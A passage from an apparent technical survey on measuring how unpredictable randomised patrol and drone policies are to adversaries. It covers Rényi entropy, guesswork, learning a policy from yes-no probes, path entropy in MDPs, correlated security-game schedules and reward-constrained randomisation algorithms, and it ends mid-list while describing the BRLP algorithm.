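For the software with one usual bid, H_½ is 4.08 bits, which puts the average between 3.0 and 16.9 guesses. For four equally likely bids, it is 2 bits, and the average is between 1.7 and 4. H_½ is now higher for the policy that takes more guesses, but the ranges overlap, so H_½ doesn't rank policies perfectly either. It ranks drones A and B the wrong way round, as Shannon's entropy does. The lower limit also weakens as the list gets longer, and Rioul shows that no positive constant could replace the factor that depends on n.

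Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) applied the same distinction to language models. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, they estimated how uncertain several models were while solving mathematics problems and tested whether this predicted wrong answers. They proved that measures of order above 1 depend closely on the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), while order 1/2 also responds to how the remaining probability is spread. Among signals that needed no extra computation by the model, order 1/2 gave the best prediction in 10 of 13 settings. This shows that the choice of order can matter in practice, although the study was about predicting mistakes and nobody in it was trying to guess the models' output.

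### When the adversary settles for a chance of success

Entropy can also be a poor measure of protection when the adversary will act on a good guess. Suppose a patrol takes its favourite route with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks one of 32 others at random, each with probability 1/64. Its entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 bits. A second patrol picks one of eight routes with equal probability, so its entropy is 3 bits. An adversary with one guess can find the first patrol half the time, but the second one time in eight.

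Min-entropy ranks these patrols correctly for such an adversary, at 1 bit for the first and 3 bits for the second, but the ranking depends on the order of the entropy. The first patrol has 4.47 bits at order 1/2, 3.5 at order 1 and 1.96 at order 2, while the second has 3 bits at every order. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reports a similar result by Smith for communication channels, whose ranking by Shannon entropy is in general unrelated to their ranking by the chance that one guess fails.

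An adversary may instead keep guessing until its chance of success reaches a set level. To reach 50%, it needs one guess against the first patrol and four against the second, but to reach 90%, it needs 27 against the first and 8 against the second. In *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology*, Pliam (1998) called it a common misconception that entropy indicates how much work such a search takes. Glaser (2025) recounts in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* that Pliam later proved that Shannon entropy alone gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the guesses needed for a set chance of success. Glaser's own approximation also uses the variance of log2(1/p), which measures how unevenly the probability is spread.

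A policy can take more guesses on average than another and still be more likely to be guessed early. *Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (Rezaee, Beirami and colleagues, 2017) compares random strings with the same total entropy, making the string longer when its characters are less random. It proves that, for long strings, uniformly random characters take the fewest guesses on average but are the safest against an adversary with a limited number of guesses. In one example, nine fair coin tosses and 22 tosses of a coin that lands on one side 8.2% of the time both have 9 bits of entropy. The fair tosses take 256.5 guesses on average, while the biased ones take more than 900, by Arikan's lower bound. But the first guess is right 15% of the time for the biased tosses and 0.2% of the time for the fair ones.

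Maximizing entropy can conflict with maximizing the number of questions the adversary must ask, because a less random string may be longer. With a fixed list of actions, the uniform policy maximizes both, but a minimum reward requirement can rule that policy out and bring the conflict back.

The operator should therefore choose a measure to fit the adversary. Entropy suits an adversary that can ask about any set of actions and wants to be certain, while guesswork suits one that must try actions one at a time until it succeeds. Min-entropy is the right measure against a single guess, and the sum of the k largest probabilities is the right measure against k guesses. An operator who doesn't know how many guesses to expect can compare two policies' sums for every k, and safely prefer the policy whose sum is lower for some k and higher for none.

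## How hard is it to learn a randomised policy that the adversary does not know?

So far the adversary has known the policy's probabilities and lacked only the outcome of today's draw. An adversary that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them from the answers it gets, and each probe tests a freshly drawn action. Learning that today's heading isn't north doesn't rule out north tomorrow.

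A deterministic policy gives little protection here, because an adversary that knows the policy is deterministic can learn it by seeing the agent's full heading once in each state. Yes-no questions take a little longer, but the earlier question counts still apply because every draw in a given state gives the same heading.

An adversary needs more evidence if it doesn't know that the policy is deterministic. A run of flights north could come from a drone that always flies north or from one that flies north 95% of the time. The adversary needs to see 59 flights north in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the drone flies elsewhere less than 5% of the time.

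### Estimating one probability

Suppose the adversary asks "Is it heading north?" on k independent flights, and each yes scores 1 and each no scores 0. If p is the true probability of north, a single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Because the flights are independent, the average of the k scores has variance p(1 − p)/k and standard error √(p(1 − p)/k).

The average falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. To estimate p to within 0.05 at that confidence, the adversary therefore needs

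k ≥ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

The adversary needs 385 probes when p is 0.5 and 139 when p is 0.9. Halving the margin of error quadruples both numbers. The adversary doesn't know p when it starts, so it has to plan for 385 probes or revise its plan as the answers come in.

*Fisher information* measures how much one answer reveals about p. It is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the answer's probability, as p varies. The slope is 1/p for a yes and −1/(1 − p) for a no, so the average square is

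p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

One answer carries 4 units of information when p is 0.5 and 11.1 when p is 0.9. Information from independent answers adds up. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, the variance of any unbiased estimate of p is at least 1 divided by the total information. For k answers, this bound is p(1 − p)/k. Simple counting achieves it, so no unbiased method can have a lower variance.

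A fair coin toss is therefore the hardest yes-no choice to estimate if the adversary cares about absolute error. But a margin of 0.05 is useless for an action with a probability of 0.01, and estimating that probability to within half a percentage point takes 1,522 probes. A smuggler who wants to use the valley that the patrol rarely visits may have to wait for more than 139 probes.

### Learning the whole policy from yes-no answers

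A lookout who sees the drone's actual heading learns something about the probability of every heading from each sighting. After k sightings, the expected squared error of the estimated policy is the sum of p(1 − p) over all headings, divided by k. The sum is 0.75 for a uniform choice among four headings, 0.40 for the probabilities 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and 0 for a deterministic policy.

The adversary learns more slowly from questions about single actions than from full sightings. If it divides its questions evenly among n actions, each action gets 1/n of them, so the squared error is n times what the same number of full sightings would give.

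Better questions can't remove this penalty in the worst case. In *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints*, Acharya, Canonne and colleagues (2020) studied how many independent draws it takes to learn a distribution when each draw yields an answer of only a few bits. Suppose there are n possible actions and the estimate must be within ε of the true distribution in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. The number of draws needed is proportional to n/ε² for an observer who sees each action in full, and to n²/ε² for one who gets one-bit answers. Going from four routes to sixteen therefore multiplies the number of full observations needed by about four and the number of yes-no queries by about sixteen.

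Acharya and colleagues also proved that choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't improve this rate. By contrast, Huffman's tree for identifying a single action depends on choosing questions this way. The halving strategy fails here because the adversary gets only one question about each draw.

Many policies are easier to learn than the worst case, and for those, earlier answers do help. If the adversary could divide its questions among the actions in the best possible way, it would ask about each action in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that action. The squared error would then be the square of the sum of these roots, divided by the number of questions. For a uniform choice among 101 bids, that is 100 divided by the number of questions. If the buyer's software instead makes its usual bid 90% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly from 100 others,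 it is about 12 divided by the number of questions. The adversary could learn this second policy about as accurately with an eighth of the questions.

The adversary can't divide its questions in this way at first, because it doesn't know the probabilities. Chen, Kairouz and Özgür (2021), in *Pointwise Bounds for Distribution Estimation under Communication Constraints*, solve this with a first round of questions that gives a rough estimate and a second round suited to that estimate. With enough draws, the squared error of their method is proportional to the square of √p1 + ... + √pn, which equals 2^H_½, unless full sightings would be no more accurate. They also prove that no method can do much better. The same quantity bounds guesswork, so a policy that takes many guesses will also tend to take many yes-no probes to learn.

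For some very uneven policies, Chen and colleagues found that one-bit answers give the same rate of learning as full sightings. One example is a geometric distribution, in which each action is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before. In their simulations, the error stayed nearly constant as they added actions, while the error of a method designed for the worst case grew in proportion to the number of actions. However, the number of draws the guarantee requires can grow with the cube of the number of actions, so it may not help an adversary facing a policy with hundreds of actions.

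An adversary may want less than the full distribution, such as a seller who only cares about a buyer's average bid. *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) gives a method for estimating an average from one yes-no answer per draw. It needs nearly as few draws as the best method that sees the full values. *Non-Adaptive 1-Bit Mean Estimation* (Lau and Scarlett, 2026) shows that questions fixed in advance can match the rate of adaptive ones, but they may have to ask about complicated sets of values. If each fixed question can only ask whether the value lies in a single interval, such as "below $50", the number of draws needed can rise with the width of the range in which the average might lie. A seller who has little idea of the average at first would then do better to adapt its questions.

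Checking a policy also takes fewer answers than learning one. Acharya and colleagues report that testing whether a distribution is uniform takes a number of one-bit answers proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for learning the distribution. An adversary could use such a test to find out whether an operator has abandoned a uniform patrol.

### Least inferable policies

The accuracy of an observer's estimate depends on how much each sighting reveals and how many sightings the observer gets. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) designs policies that limit both. The agent must reach a target with at least a set probability, while an observer watches some of the states and tries to estimate the probabilities of moving from each one to the next state. The observer sees the agent's moves from those states in full, so its task is easier than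 that of an adversary who can only ask yes-no questions.

The *transition information* of a watched state is 1 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all possible next states, where p is the probability of moving to each one. The *expected total information* is the sum, over all watched states, of the transition information times the expected number of visits. The agent can lower this total by randomising more evenly in watched states or by visiting them less often.

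The method for finding the best policy resembles the linear program of 2006, with an added constraint that the agent must reach its target with the set probability. The total information isn't linear in the program's variables, but Karabag and colleagues proved that it is convex, so standard software can find the global minimum. Solving the problem took under 0.6 seconds for a map of about 1,600 squares.

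On that map, walls separated four regions connected by bridges. The agent moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slipped in another direction otherwise. When the observer could see all the regions, the best policy gave the observer an expected 81.9 sightings and 152.2 units of information, or about 1.9 units per sighting. In the open, an agent that always chose the same direction would have given away about 2.9 units per sighting. The agent randomised only between directions that led towards its target, because a longer route would have given the observer more sightings.

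Hiding parts of the map from the observer lowered the total only to 146.0 units and 78.9 sightings. The agent often detoured through the hidden areas, but not when it was far from them, because it would have been visible on the way. An operator's gain from avoiding watched places therefore depends on where those places are, and in this example it was about 4%.

The policy also had a weakness that its measure didn't capture. The agent's individual steps were random, but it always left each region by the same bridge, so an adversary could exploit this by waiting at the bridges. When the researchers added a penalty for predictable exits, the agent varied its bridges, but the expected number of sightings rose to 98.4.

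#### Why more entropy can make a policy easier to learn

Karabag and colleagues argue that maximising entropy doesn't necessarily limit what an observer can infer. For example, each time a drone visits a watched junction, it either moves on, with probability p, or circles back. It makes 1/p visits on average, and the observer gains 1/(2p(1 − p)) units of information from each one. The table compares the information gained with the path entropy, the entropy of the whole sequence of moves.

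| Chance of moving on | Expected visits | Path entropy (bits) | Expected total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 3.4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 4.69 | 55.6 |

A drone that nearly always circles back has the most unpredictable path, because nobody can tell how many times it will go round. But the observer sees it make the same choice ten times per flight. Even a drone that decides by a fair coin toss, which has the highest entropy at each visit, reveals more than one that moves on two times in three.

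The researchers found the same effect on a smaller map of 11 by 11 squares, where they compared their policy with three that maximised path entropy. They had to limit the average time these three spent on the map, because otherwise the entropy could grow without end. With a limit of 15 steps, the maximum-entropy policy behaved much like theirs. With limits of 60 and 120 steps, the agent wandered through the watched squares, and the observer saw it often enough to infer its probabilities.

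This is good evidence against using path entropy to measure how hard a policy is to learn. It isn't evidence against high entropy at a single step when the number of visits is fixed, because evenly spread probabilities then minimise the transition information and maximise the entropy.

The information measure assigns infinite information to a deterministic move, because the observed frequency is exactly right after one observation. But an observer who doesn't already know that the move is deterministic can't tell that the estimate is right. The proofs give only a lower limit on the observer's error, much as entropy gives only a lower limit on the number of questions. They also assume the agent keeps the same policy throughout, so they don't cover an agent that changes its policy to deceive the observer. Karabag and colleagues leave that case to future work.

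### Guessing with a wrong model

An adversary can start guessing long before it has a good estimate of the policy, because it only needs to put the actions in roughly the right order. The 2006 adversary with a noisy copy of the policy was in this position.

*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Mismatched Guesswork* (Mariona, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for how many extra guesses an adversary needs on average when it tries actions in the wrong order. The number is the sum of the differences in true probability between every pair of actions it has put in the wrong order. If a drone's headings have probabilities 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the adversary tries one of the unlikely headings before the most likely one, it needs 0.76 − 0.08 = 0.68 extra guesses on average. The order of the other three doesn't matter because they are equally likely.

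They also proved that an adversary whose estimate is within total variation distance ε of the true policy needs at most 2(n − 1)ε extra guesses. For ε = 0.05, that is at most 0.3 extra guesses with four headings and 1.5 with sixteen. The adversary usually needs fewer, because it is most likely to confuse actions whose probabilities are close, and those mistakes add little to the number of guesses.

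The adversary can easily avoid large mistakes. If it sees five flights by the drone that favours north, there is a 91% chance that most of them go north. The uniform policy is the hardest to estimate, but mistakes about it don't increase the number of guesses the adversary needs. Not knowing the policy can therefore hinder the adversary's guessing far less than the number of probes needed to estimate it would suggest.

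Sometimes the adversary knows that the agent uses one of several policies, but not which one. In *Guessing Under Source Uncertainty*, Sundaresan looks for the order of guesses with the smallest worst-case penalty across the candidates. He measures the penalty by the increase in the logarithm of the expected number of guesses, and shows that a good order comes from a weighted mixture of the candidate distributions. For example, if a drone might strongly favour north or strongly favour east, the adversary should try north and east before south and west.

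For long sequences of independent choices from the same unknown policy, the adversary doesn't need a list of candidate policies. Sundaresan describes a strategy by Arikan and Merhav that tries the most uneven sequences first. For a drone that repeatedly chooses between north and east, it starts with all norths and all easts, then tries sequences with one exception, and so on. As the sequence gets longer, the penalty per choice for not knowing the policy shrinks to zero, whatever the drone's preference. The total number of guesses can still be several times higher than for an adversary that knows the policy, but it grows at essentially the same exponential rate. So keeping the probabilities secret does little to protect a long sequence.

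### What happens once the adversary has learned the policy

Learning takes time, which matters if the adversary has to act soon. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, give the example of attackers who watch the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport for 20 days before choosing a target. If a checkpoint is in place on half of all days, 20 days of watching gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The attacker in their model starts with a prior belief about the policy and updates it after each observation. If it has no initial preference among n options, it estimates the probability of an option seen o times in t observations as (o + 1)/(n + t). *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), which is about computer networks, also includes an attacker that learns from observed frequencies.

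More watching doesn't always help the attacker. In one of An and colleagues' examples, the defender can protect one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. The defender's expected loss falls from 0.497 to 0.469 when the attacker makes two observations instead of one. After two observations, the attacker often believes both targets are equally well protected and attacks the more valuable one, so the defender can guard that target more heavily. An and colleagues warn that such a plan could backfire if the defender misjudges how long the attacker has been watching.

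The advantage also shrinks as the attacker makes more observations. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) compares a defender who plans for an attacker with exactly k observations to one who assumes that the attacker knows the whole policy. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the first defender's advantage is at most proportional to √(ln(mdk)/k), where m is the number of patrols and d is the number of targets each can cover at once. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves this limit.

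A defender with very many patrols can keep a large advantage for longer, by making sure there is always a protected target that looks unprotected. But in Blum and colleagues' proof of this, misleading an attacker who has ten observations takes enough patrols to cover more than 92,000 targets at once. Their limit also doesn't hold when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, and it was in this setting that An and colleagues found large gains from planning for limited surveillance.

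Some agents want others to learn their policy, and research on them gives an idea of how long learning takes. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) considers a self-driving car that meets the same pedestrian repeatedly. A pedestrian who knows that the car stops slightly more than half the time waits, and the car scores about 1 point per meeting. A pedestrian who has seen the car only once will often guess wrongly and step out, which lowers the car's average to about −1.5. In 10,000 randomly generated games with four actions per player, policies chosen to be easy to learn scored higher on average for the first 45 rounds. After that, the policies that were best against a fully informed partner did better, because the partner had learned enough about them.

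The time an adversary needs to learn a randomised policy protects the agent only temporarily. With one yes-no probe a day, an adversary needs more than a year to estimate a probability of one half to within 0.05. But even an adversary that knows a drone chooses uniformly among four headings each day still needs an average of 2.25 single-action questions to find that day's heading. A secret deterministic policy becomes fully predictable once the adversary learns it.

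The operator can restore the delay by changing the policy, which makes old observations misleading. If the operator picks a new deterministic policy at random each morning, the drone is in effect following a randomised policy. The adversary can eventually learn the odds of each choice, but it still has to find out which policy the operator picked that day.

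## Does randomness at each step make a whole course of action unpredictable?

A patrol can be hard to predict in any single hour and still easy to predict over a whole day, because its early moves may reveal the later ones.

### The chain rule

Suppose a patroller has two areas to guard, tosses a fair coin at the start of an eight-hour shift, and stays in the area the coin picks for the whole shift. In any one hour, the patroller is equally likely to be in either area, which is 1 bit of entropy. Adding the entropy of each hour gives 8 bits. But the shift can go only two ways, each with probability 1/2, so its total entropy is 1 bit, and one yes-no question about the patroller's location at any time reveals the whole shift.

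The chain rule gives the correct total. If X1, X2, ..., XT are the patroller's positions in each hour, then

H(X1, ..., XT) = H(X1) + H(X2 | X1) + ... + H(XT | X1, ..., X(T−1)).

The left-hand side is the path entropy. Each term after the first is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a position for someone who knows the earlier ones. For the patroller who stays put, the first term is 1 and the rest are 0.

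Knowing the past can't raise the average uncertainty about the next step, so the path entropy is at most the sum of the hourly entropies. The two are equal only if the steps are independent. The table compares four patrols, each equally likely to be in either area in any hour considered alone. The last column is for a smuggler who has just seen the patroller in the other area and needs the next two hours clear.

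| Patrol | Entropy of any one hour | Path entropy of eight hours | Chance that the next two hours are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin every hour | 1 bit | 8 bits | 25% |
| Changes area with probability 0.1 every hour | 1 bit | 4.28 bits | 81% |
| Stays in one area all day | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Changes area every hour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |

The last patrol is no less predictable than the third. A smuggler who needs only one clear hour knows exactly when to come.

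### What the 2006 measure counts

Paruchuri and colleagues add up the entropy of the agent's action in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. This sum counts the coin toss once rather than eight times. In an MDP the agent's choice depends only on its current state, so the entropy of the action in that state is already a conditional entropy. Once the patroller is in an area, its only action is to stay, which adds 0 bits, so the total for the day is the 1 bit from the coin toss.

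The weighted entropy therefore measures the uncertainty that remains for an observer who sees the agent's state at every step. An observer who sees less is more uncertain. Someone who arrives at noon and hasn't seen the patroller has 1 bit of uncertainty, even though the noon action adds nothing to the weighted entropy.

The 2006 paper also tries an unweighted sum of the states' entropies. In that sum, a junction that the drone reaches on one flight in ten counts as much as one it crosses on every flight, so the result isn't the entropy of a flight.

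Even the weighted version can differ from path entropy, because it measures uncertainty about the drone's decisions, while path entropy measures uncertainty about the places it visits. If two headings lead to the same region, choosing between them by a coin toss adds 1 bit to the weighted entropy and nothing to the path entropy. If gusts of wind blow the drone off course, its path is uncertain even when its decisions are deterministic. The two measures agree when each action has only one possible outcome and different actions lead to different places.

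### Maximising path entropy

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, look for the policy with the highest path entropy. For each state, they multiply the expected number of visits by the entropy of the next state, then add up the results to get the path entropy.

Choosing evenly at every step doesn't always maximize path entropy. In one of their examples, a first choice leads either to a second choice between two routes or straight to a third route. Even odds at both choices give the three routes probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, for a path entropy of 1.5 bits. The best policy takes the branch with the second choice two times in three, so every route has probability 1/3 and the path entropy is 1.58 bits. This policy also lowers an adversary's chance of guessing the whole route from 50% to 33%.

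The maximum doesn't always exist, and Savas and colleagues show how to check which of three cases applies:

- **Finite.** The agent must end in a fixed routine, such as staying at its target, and can't put this off indefinitely.
- **Infinite.** The agent can go on making random moves forever. Any policy that does so has infinite path entropy, whether it chooses between two areas with odds of 50:50 or 99:1, so the measure can't tell a good patrol from a poor one.
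- **Unbounded.** Every fixed policy has finite path entropy, but there is always another policy with more. This happens when the agent can repeat a fixed routine for as long as it likes before moving on.

The path entropy of the drone that circles a junction, from the comparison with least inferable policies, has no maximum. If the drone moves on with probability 1/100 at each visit, its path entropy is 8.1 bits, and a smaller probability would give more. Yet a prediction that it will circle once more is right 99% of the time. A policy with high path entropy can thus have very predictable steps, just as a predictable day can consist of unpredictable hours. As in that comparison, limiting the expected time the agent may take makes the maximum finite.

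The method also handles tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the red squares, and eventually reach the target and stay there". It combines the MDP with an automaton that tracks the agent's progress, so each state of the combined model records where the agent is and what it has done so far. The task then becomes a requirement to reach certain states with at least a given probability. The resulting optimisation problem is convex, so standard software can find the best policy.

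How much randomness a task allows depends heavily on the time available. On one map, the agent needed at least 14 steps on average to reach its target. It kept to the shortest paths when it had only 14 steps, but used many more paths when it had 60. On another map, the researchers gave the agent 33 steps and added up to four checkpoints, one at a time. With each addition, both the path entropy and the number of yes-no questions an observer needed fell. The number of questions fell most sharply when the checkpoints forced the agent along an S-shaped route that left hardly any time for detours.

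Savas and colleagues compared their method with those of the 2006 paper in a randomly generated MDP with 200 states. When the agent had to complete its task with a probability of at least 0.5, an observer needed about twice as many questions against their method as against the 2006 method that sets a minimum probability for each action. But the observer asked about the agent's next state, not its choice of action. The newer method can prefer actions with uncertain outcomes, while the 2006 methods only randomise the agent's decisions. Both kinds of uncertainty make it harder for an adversary to predict where the drone will be, but a policy that relies on the wind may help an adversary who wants to know what the drone has decided.

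### Endless patrols

A patrol with no planned end needs a different measure. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) uses the entropy rate, which is the limit of the path entropy of the first k steps divided by k, as k grows. It equals the average entropy of the next state, with each current state weighted by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run. The entropy rate is 1 bit per hour for the patroller who tosses a coin every hour and 0 for the one who tosses once and stays.

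The highest rate again needn't come from even odds. A guard at a gate, for example, can either stay there for the next hour or spend that hour walking down a dead-end road and the following hour walking back. The guard can choose only at the gate and, with even odds, is there two-thirds of the time, so the rate is 0.67 bits per hour. Choosing the road only 38% of the time raises the rate to its maximum of 0.69, because the guard chooses more often, which more than offsets each choice being slightly more predictable.

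Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to certain squares forever. One-way passages connected five regions, and the robot could settle either in one region or in a pair that it could move between. Under the best policy, the robot settled in the pair, because a larger area leaves more room for random movement. It chose between moves with equal probability only near the centre of each region.

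Once the robot had settled, an observer needed an average of 2.56 yes-no questions per step to find its next square. The observer needed none against a policy that maximised total path entropy, because that policy eventually became deterministic to keep its total finite. It was unpredictable only on the way to its final routine. The researchers describe the 2.56 as the weight of a Huffman tree, but a Huffman tree for five possible next squares averages at most 2.4 questions, so the figure probably comes from the 2006 paper's single-action formula.

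The entropy rate has the opposite weakness. It is a long-run average, which a finite journey doesn't affect, so Chen and colleagues let the robot travel to its patrol area by a deterministic policy. An attacker could ambush it on the way. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method of Savas and colleagues for the journey, which seems sensible for any patrol that must first fly to its area.

### When the agent can't see its own state

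*Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), considers agents with noisy or incomplete sensors, which, unlike the agents discussed so far, may not know exactly where they are. The outside observer sees the agent's past states and tries to predict future ones, so it may know more about the agent's position than the agent does.

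Savas and colleagues proved that poor sensors can't raise an agent's maximum path entropy, although they might seem likely to make the agent more erratic and therefore harder to predict. An agent with perfect sensors can simulate the poor readings with random draws and act on them, so it can match anything that an agent with poor sensors does.

Poor sensing does not always reduce the path entropy an agent can achieve. In a six-state example, the best policy for an agent that received no useful observations matched the path entropy of a fully sighted agent at every reward floor tested. In a 15-state example, the blind agent had to be certain of reaching its target. Without memory, its path entropy was 0 because it could only follow the shortest path. Adding a step counter let it randomise at steps where a detour was safe and act predictably at steps where it had to make a particular move.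 Path entropy rose as the counter was given more settings, up to five, and then levelled off below what a sighted agent could achieve.

That gap may overstate the effect of blindness. Finding the best policy under partial observation is intractable in general, so the researchers fixed how the agent's memory worked and ran a search that finds only local optima. The true maximum lies between their result and that of the sighted agent.

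Even so, an approximate answer can help. On a map of four rooms, the agent could see which room it was in and where it stood relative to the doors, but not its exact square. It had just enough time to reach the target by a shortest path. A policy designed only to meet the reward floor always went through the same room, while the one designed for high entropy went through each of two rooms equally often.

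### Watching one place to learn about another

The protection of different places can also be correlated. In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) give the example of two rangers who protect four areas of a nature reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The planner first decides how likely each area should be to have a ranger at each time, then chooses randomly among complete schedules in a way that produces those probabilities. Conventional algorithms use as few schedules as possible to make the computation easier.

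In the example, three schedules are enough to give every area its intended probability of protection. But a poacher who watches a single area in the morning can always find an unguarded one in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, the third schedule is in use, and two particular areas will be empty later. If not, the first or second is in use, and both leave the bottom-left area empty. A mixture of three schedules can't have more than log2(3) = 1.58 bits of entropy, however many areas and hours it covers.

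Xu and colleagues call this the curse of correlation, and they proved that no defender can avoid it entirely. If all the rangers are always on duty and the watched area is only sometimes guarded, observing it reduces the average uncertainty about the other areas, because a ranger in one area can't be in another.

The effect can be small, though. If six patrols protect 20 targets and every set of six is equally likely, each target has a patrol 30% of the time. An attacker who sees a patrol at one target can lower the estimated chance of a patrol at each other target to 26%. If the attacker sees no patrol there, the estimate rises to 32%.

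Their remedy is to keep the planned probabilities and choose the highest-entropy mixture of schedules that produces them. The defender gives up no coverage and does exactly as well as before against an attacker who sees nothing. In simulated air marshal schedules with 100 flights to protect, a conventional algorithm used 53 schedules on average. An attacker who knew them could identify the day's schedule with at most six set questions. The maximum-entropy method drew 100,000 schedules, and nearly all of them were different.

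The mixture is hard to compute. Drawing a schedule from it is as hard as computing a weighted count of all feasible schedules, and there can be exponentially many. Xu and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard even with two time periods, so researchers believe it has no efficient general solution. They found efficient methods for a small fixed number of patrollers and for air marshals who fly round trips. With two patrollers, for example, the planner can compute a weighted count of the ways to reach each pair of positions by noon, then use those counts to compute the afternoon's. For other cases they offer a faster heuristic, which did slightly worse than the exact method in most tests.

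A defender who knows exactly which target the attacker watches can do better with a plan made for that case than with the maximum-entropy mixture. But the mixture did better when the defender had a wrong belief about the watched target, including when the attacker planted that belief. All these tests used randomly generated games in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. In other games, leaked information can sometimes help the defender, so the benefit of hiding it may be smaller.

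### How long an answer stays useful

The 2006 model lets the adversary keep asking until it has found the agent's action in each state. In practice, the agent may leave a state before the adversary has finished asking. If a drone picks one of four headings with equal probability for each leg of its flight, and there is time for only one single-action question per leg, an adversary that asks and then guesses is right half the time.

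On the next leg the drone draws a new heading, so the adversary has to start again. An adversary who can see the drone's position doesn't need the old answer to know where the drone is now. Its chance of being right is therefore 50% on every leg. If the drone keeps one heading for the whole flight, the adversary can combine the answers, and its chance rises from 50% on the first leg to 75% on the second and 100% on the third.

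Frequent random choices protect the agent by increasing the path entropy and by limiting the number of questions the adversary can ask about each choice. The adversary can't save questions from one leg for another, so its chance of success on each leg matters more than the total number of questions for the flight.

The timing of the agent's random choices also matters. A drone could draw its entire route before take-off or draw each turn when it reaches the junction. Both methods can give every route the same probability, and so the same path entropy. But an adversary who gets hold of the flight plan can learn the whole route if it was drawn before take-off, whereas later turns haven't been chosen yet if the drone draws them at each junction. The policies of Savas and colleagues make their random choices step by step, as in the second method.

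When steps are correlated, answers go out of date gradually. For the patroller who changes area with probability 0.1 every hour, a sighting is still right 90% of the time after one hour, 82% after two and 66% after five. Xu and colleagues found a similar decline in simulations where two patrollers moved between nine areas and an attacker watched some of the areas at the start and struck at the end. With maximum-entropy schedules, the early sightings became less useful as the number of time periods grew. With nine periods, even an attacker who had watched six areas did little better than one who had watched none. Against the conventional schedules, the attacker kept gaining from each extra area it watched.

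## How much task performance must the agent give up to be unpredictable?

A drone that always flies north earns 10 points per flight, and one that picks its heading uniformly earns 7. An operator who can't accept losing 3 points may still accept losing 1, and then has to choose among the policies that earn at least 9. Paruchuri and colleagues turned this choice into an optimisation problem. The operator sets a minimum reward, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn at least that much.

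### The linear program and the floor

The planner starts from the linear program described earlier, in which x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. An ordinary planner maximises the total reward subject to one constraint for every state j:

(sum of x(j, a) over all actions) − (sum of p(s, a, j) × x(s, a) over all states and actions) = α(j).

The first sum is the expected number of times the agent acts in j. The second is the expected number of times it arrives there from an earlier step, since p(s, a, j) is the probability that action a in state s leads to j. Their difference must equal α(j), the expected number of times the agent starts in j. No x can be negative.

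Now let y(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, which is the sum of x(s, a) over its actions. The policy's probability of taking a in s is x(s, a)/y(s), so for an agent that starts once, the weighted entropy is

H_W = sum of x(s, a) × log2(y(s)/x(s, a)) over all states and actions.

The floor adds one more linear constraint, that the total reward must be at least E_min. Only the new objective, H_W, makes the problem nonlinear. If E_min equals the highest possible reward, the solution is the most random of the optimal policies, which is usually deterministic. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest solving the problem for a range of floors and looking at the trade-off before choosing one.

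### Three ways to randomise

The first of the three 2006 algorithms maximises H_W directly with a nonlinear solver. Paruchuri and colleagues thought this could be intractable, so they added two that need only linear programs.

CRLP, short for "convex combination for randomisation", mixes the best policy with a very random one:

1. Solve the ordinary linear program to get the best policy's visits, x*.
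2. Compute the visits x̄ of a highly random policy, normally the uniform one.
3. Set β to (best reward − floor) / (best reward − random policy's reward).
4. Use the visits (1 − β)x* + βx̄, and convert them into a policy.

Reward is linear in the visits, so the mixture's reward equals the floor. With a floor of 9, the drone has β = (10 − 9)/(10 − 7) = 1/3. It flies north with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.083.

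Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this mixture earns the most reward of any plan that takes every action in every state at least β times as often as the random policy does. That minimum requires βx̄ of the visits. The remaining visits must satisfy the original constraints with every starting number multiplied by 1 − β, so the best use of them is the best policy's visits multiplied by the same factor.

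The weakness of CRLP is that it forces the agent to keep visiting places only because a random agent would. BRLP, "binary search for randomisation", drops that requirement. It asks only that in each state the agent visits, every action has at least β times its probability under the random policy. With four actions and a uniform random policy, the minimum is β/4. For a fixed β this is again a linear constraint, but the reward no longer falls in a straight line as β rises, so the algorithm has to search:

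1. Start with β = 1/2 and solve the linear program.
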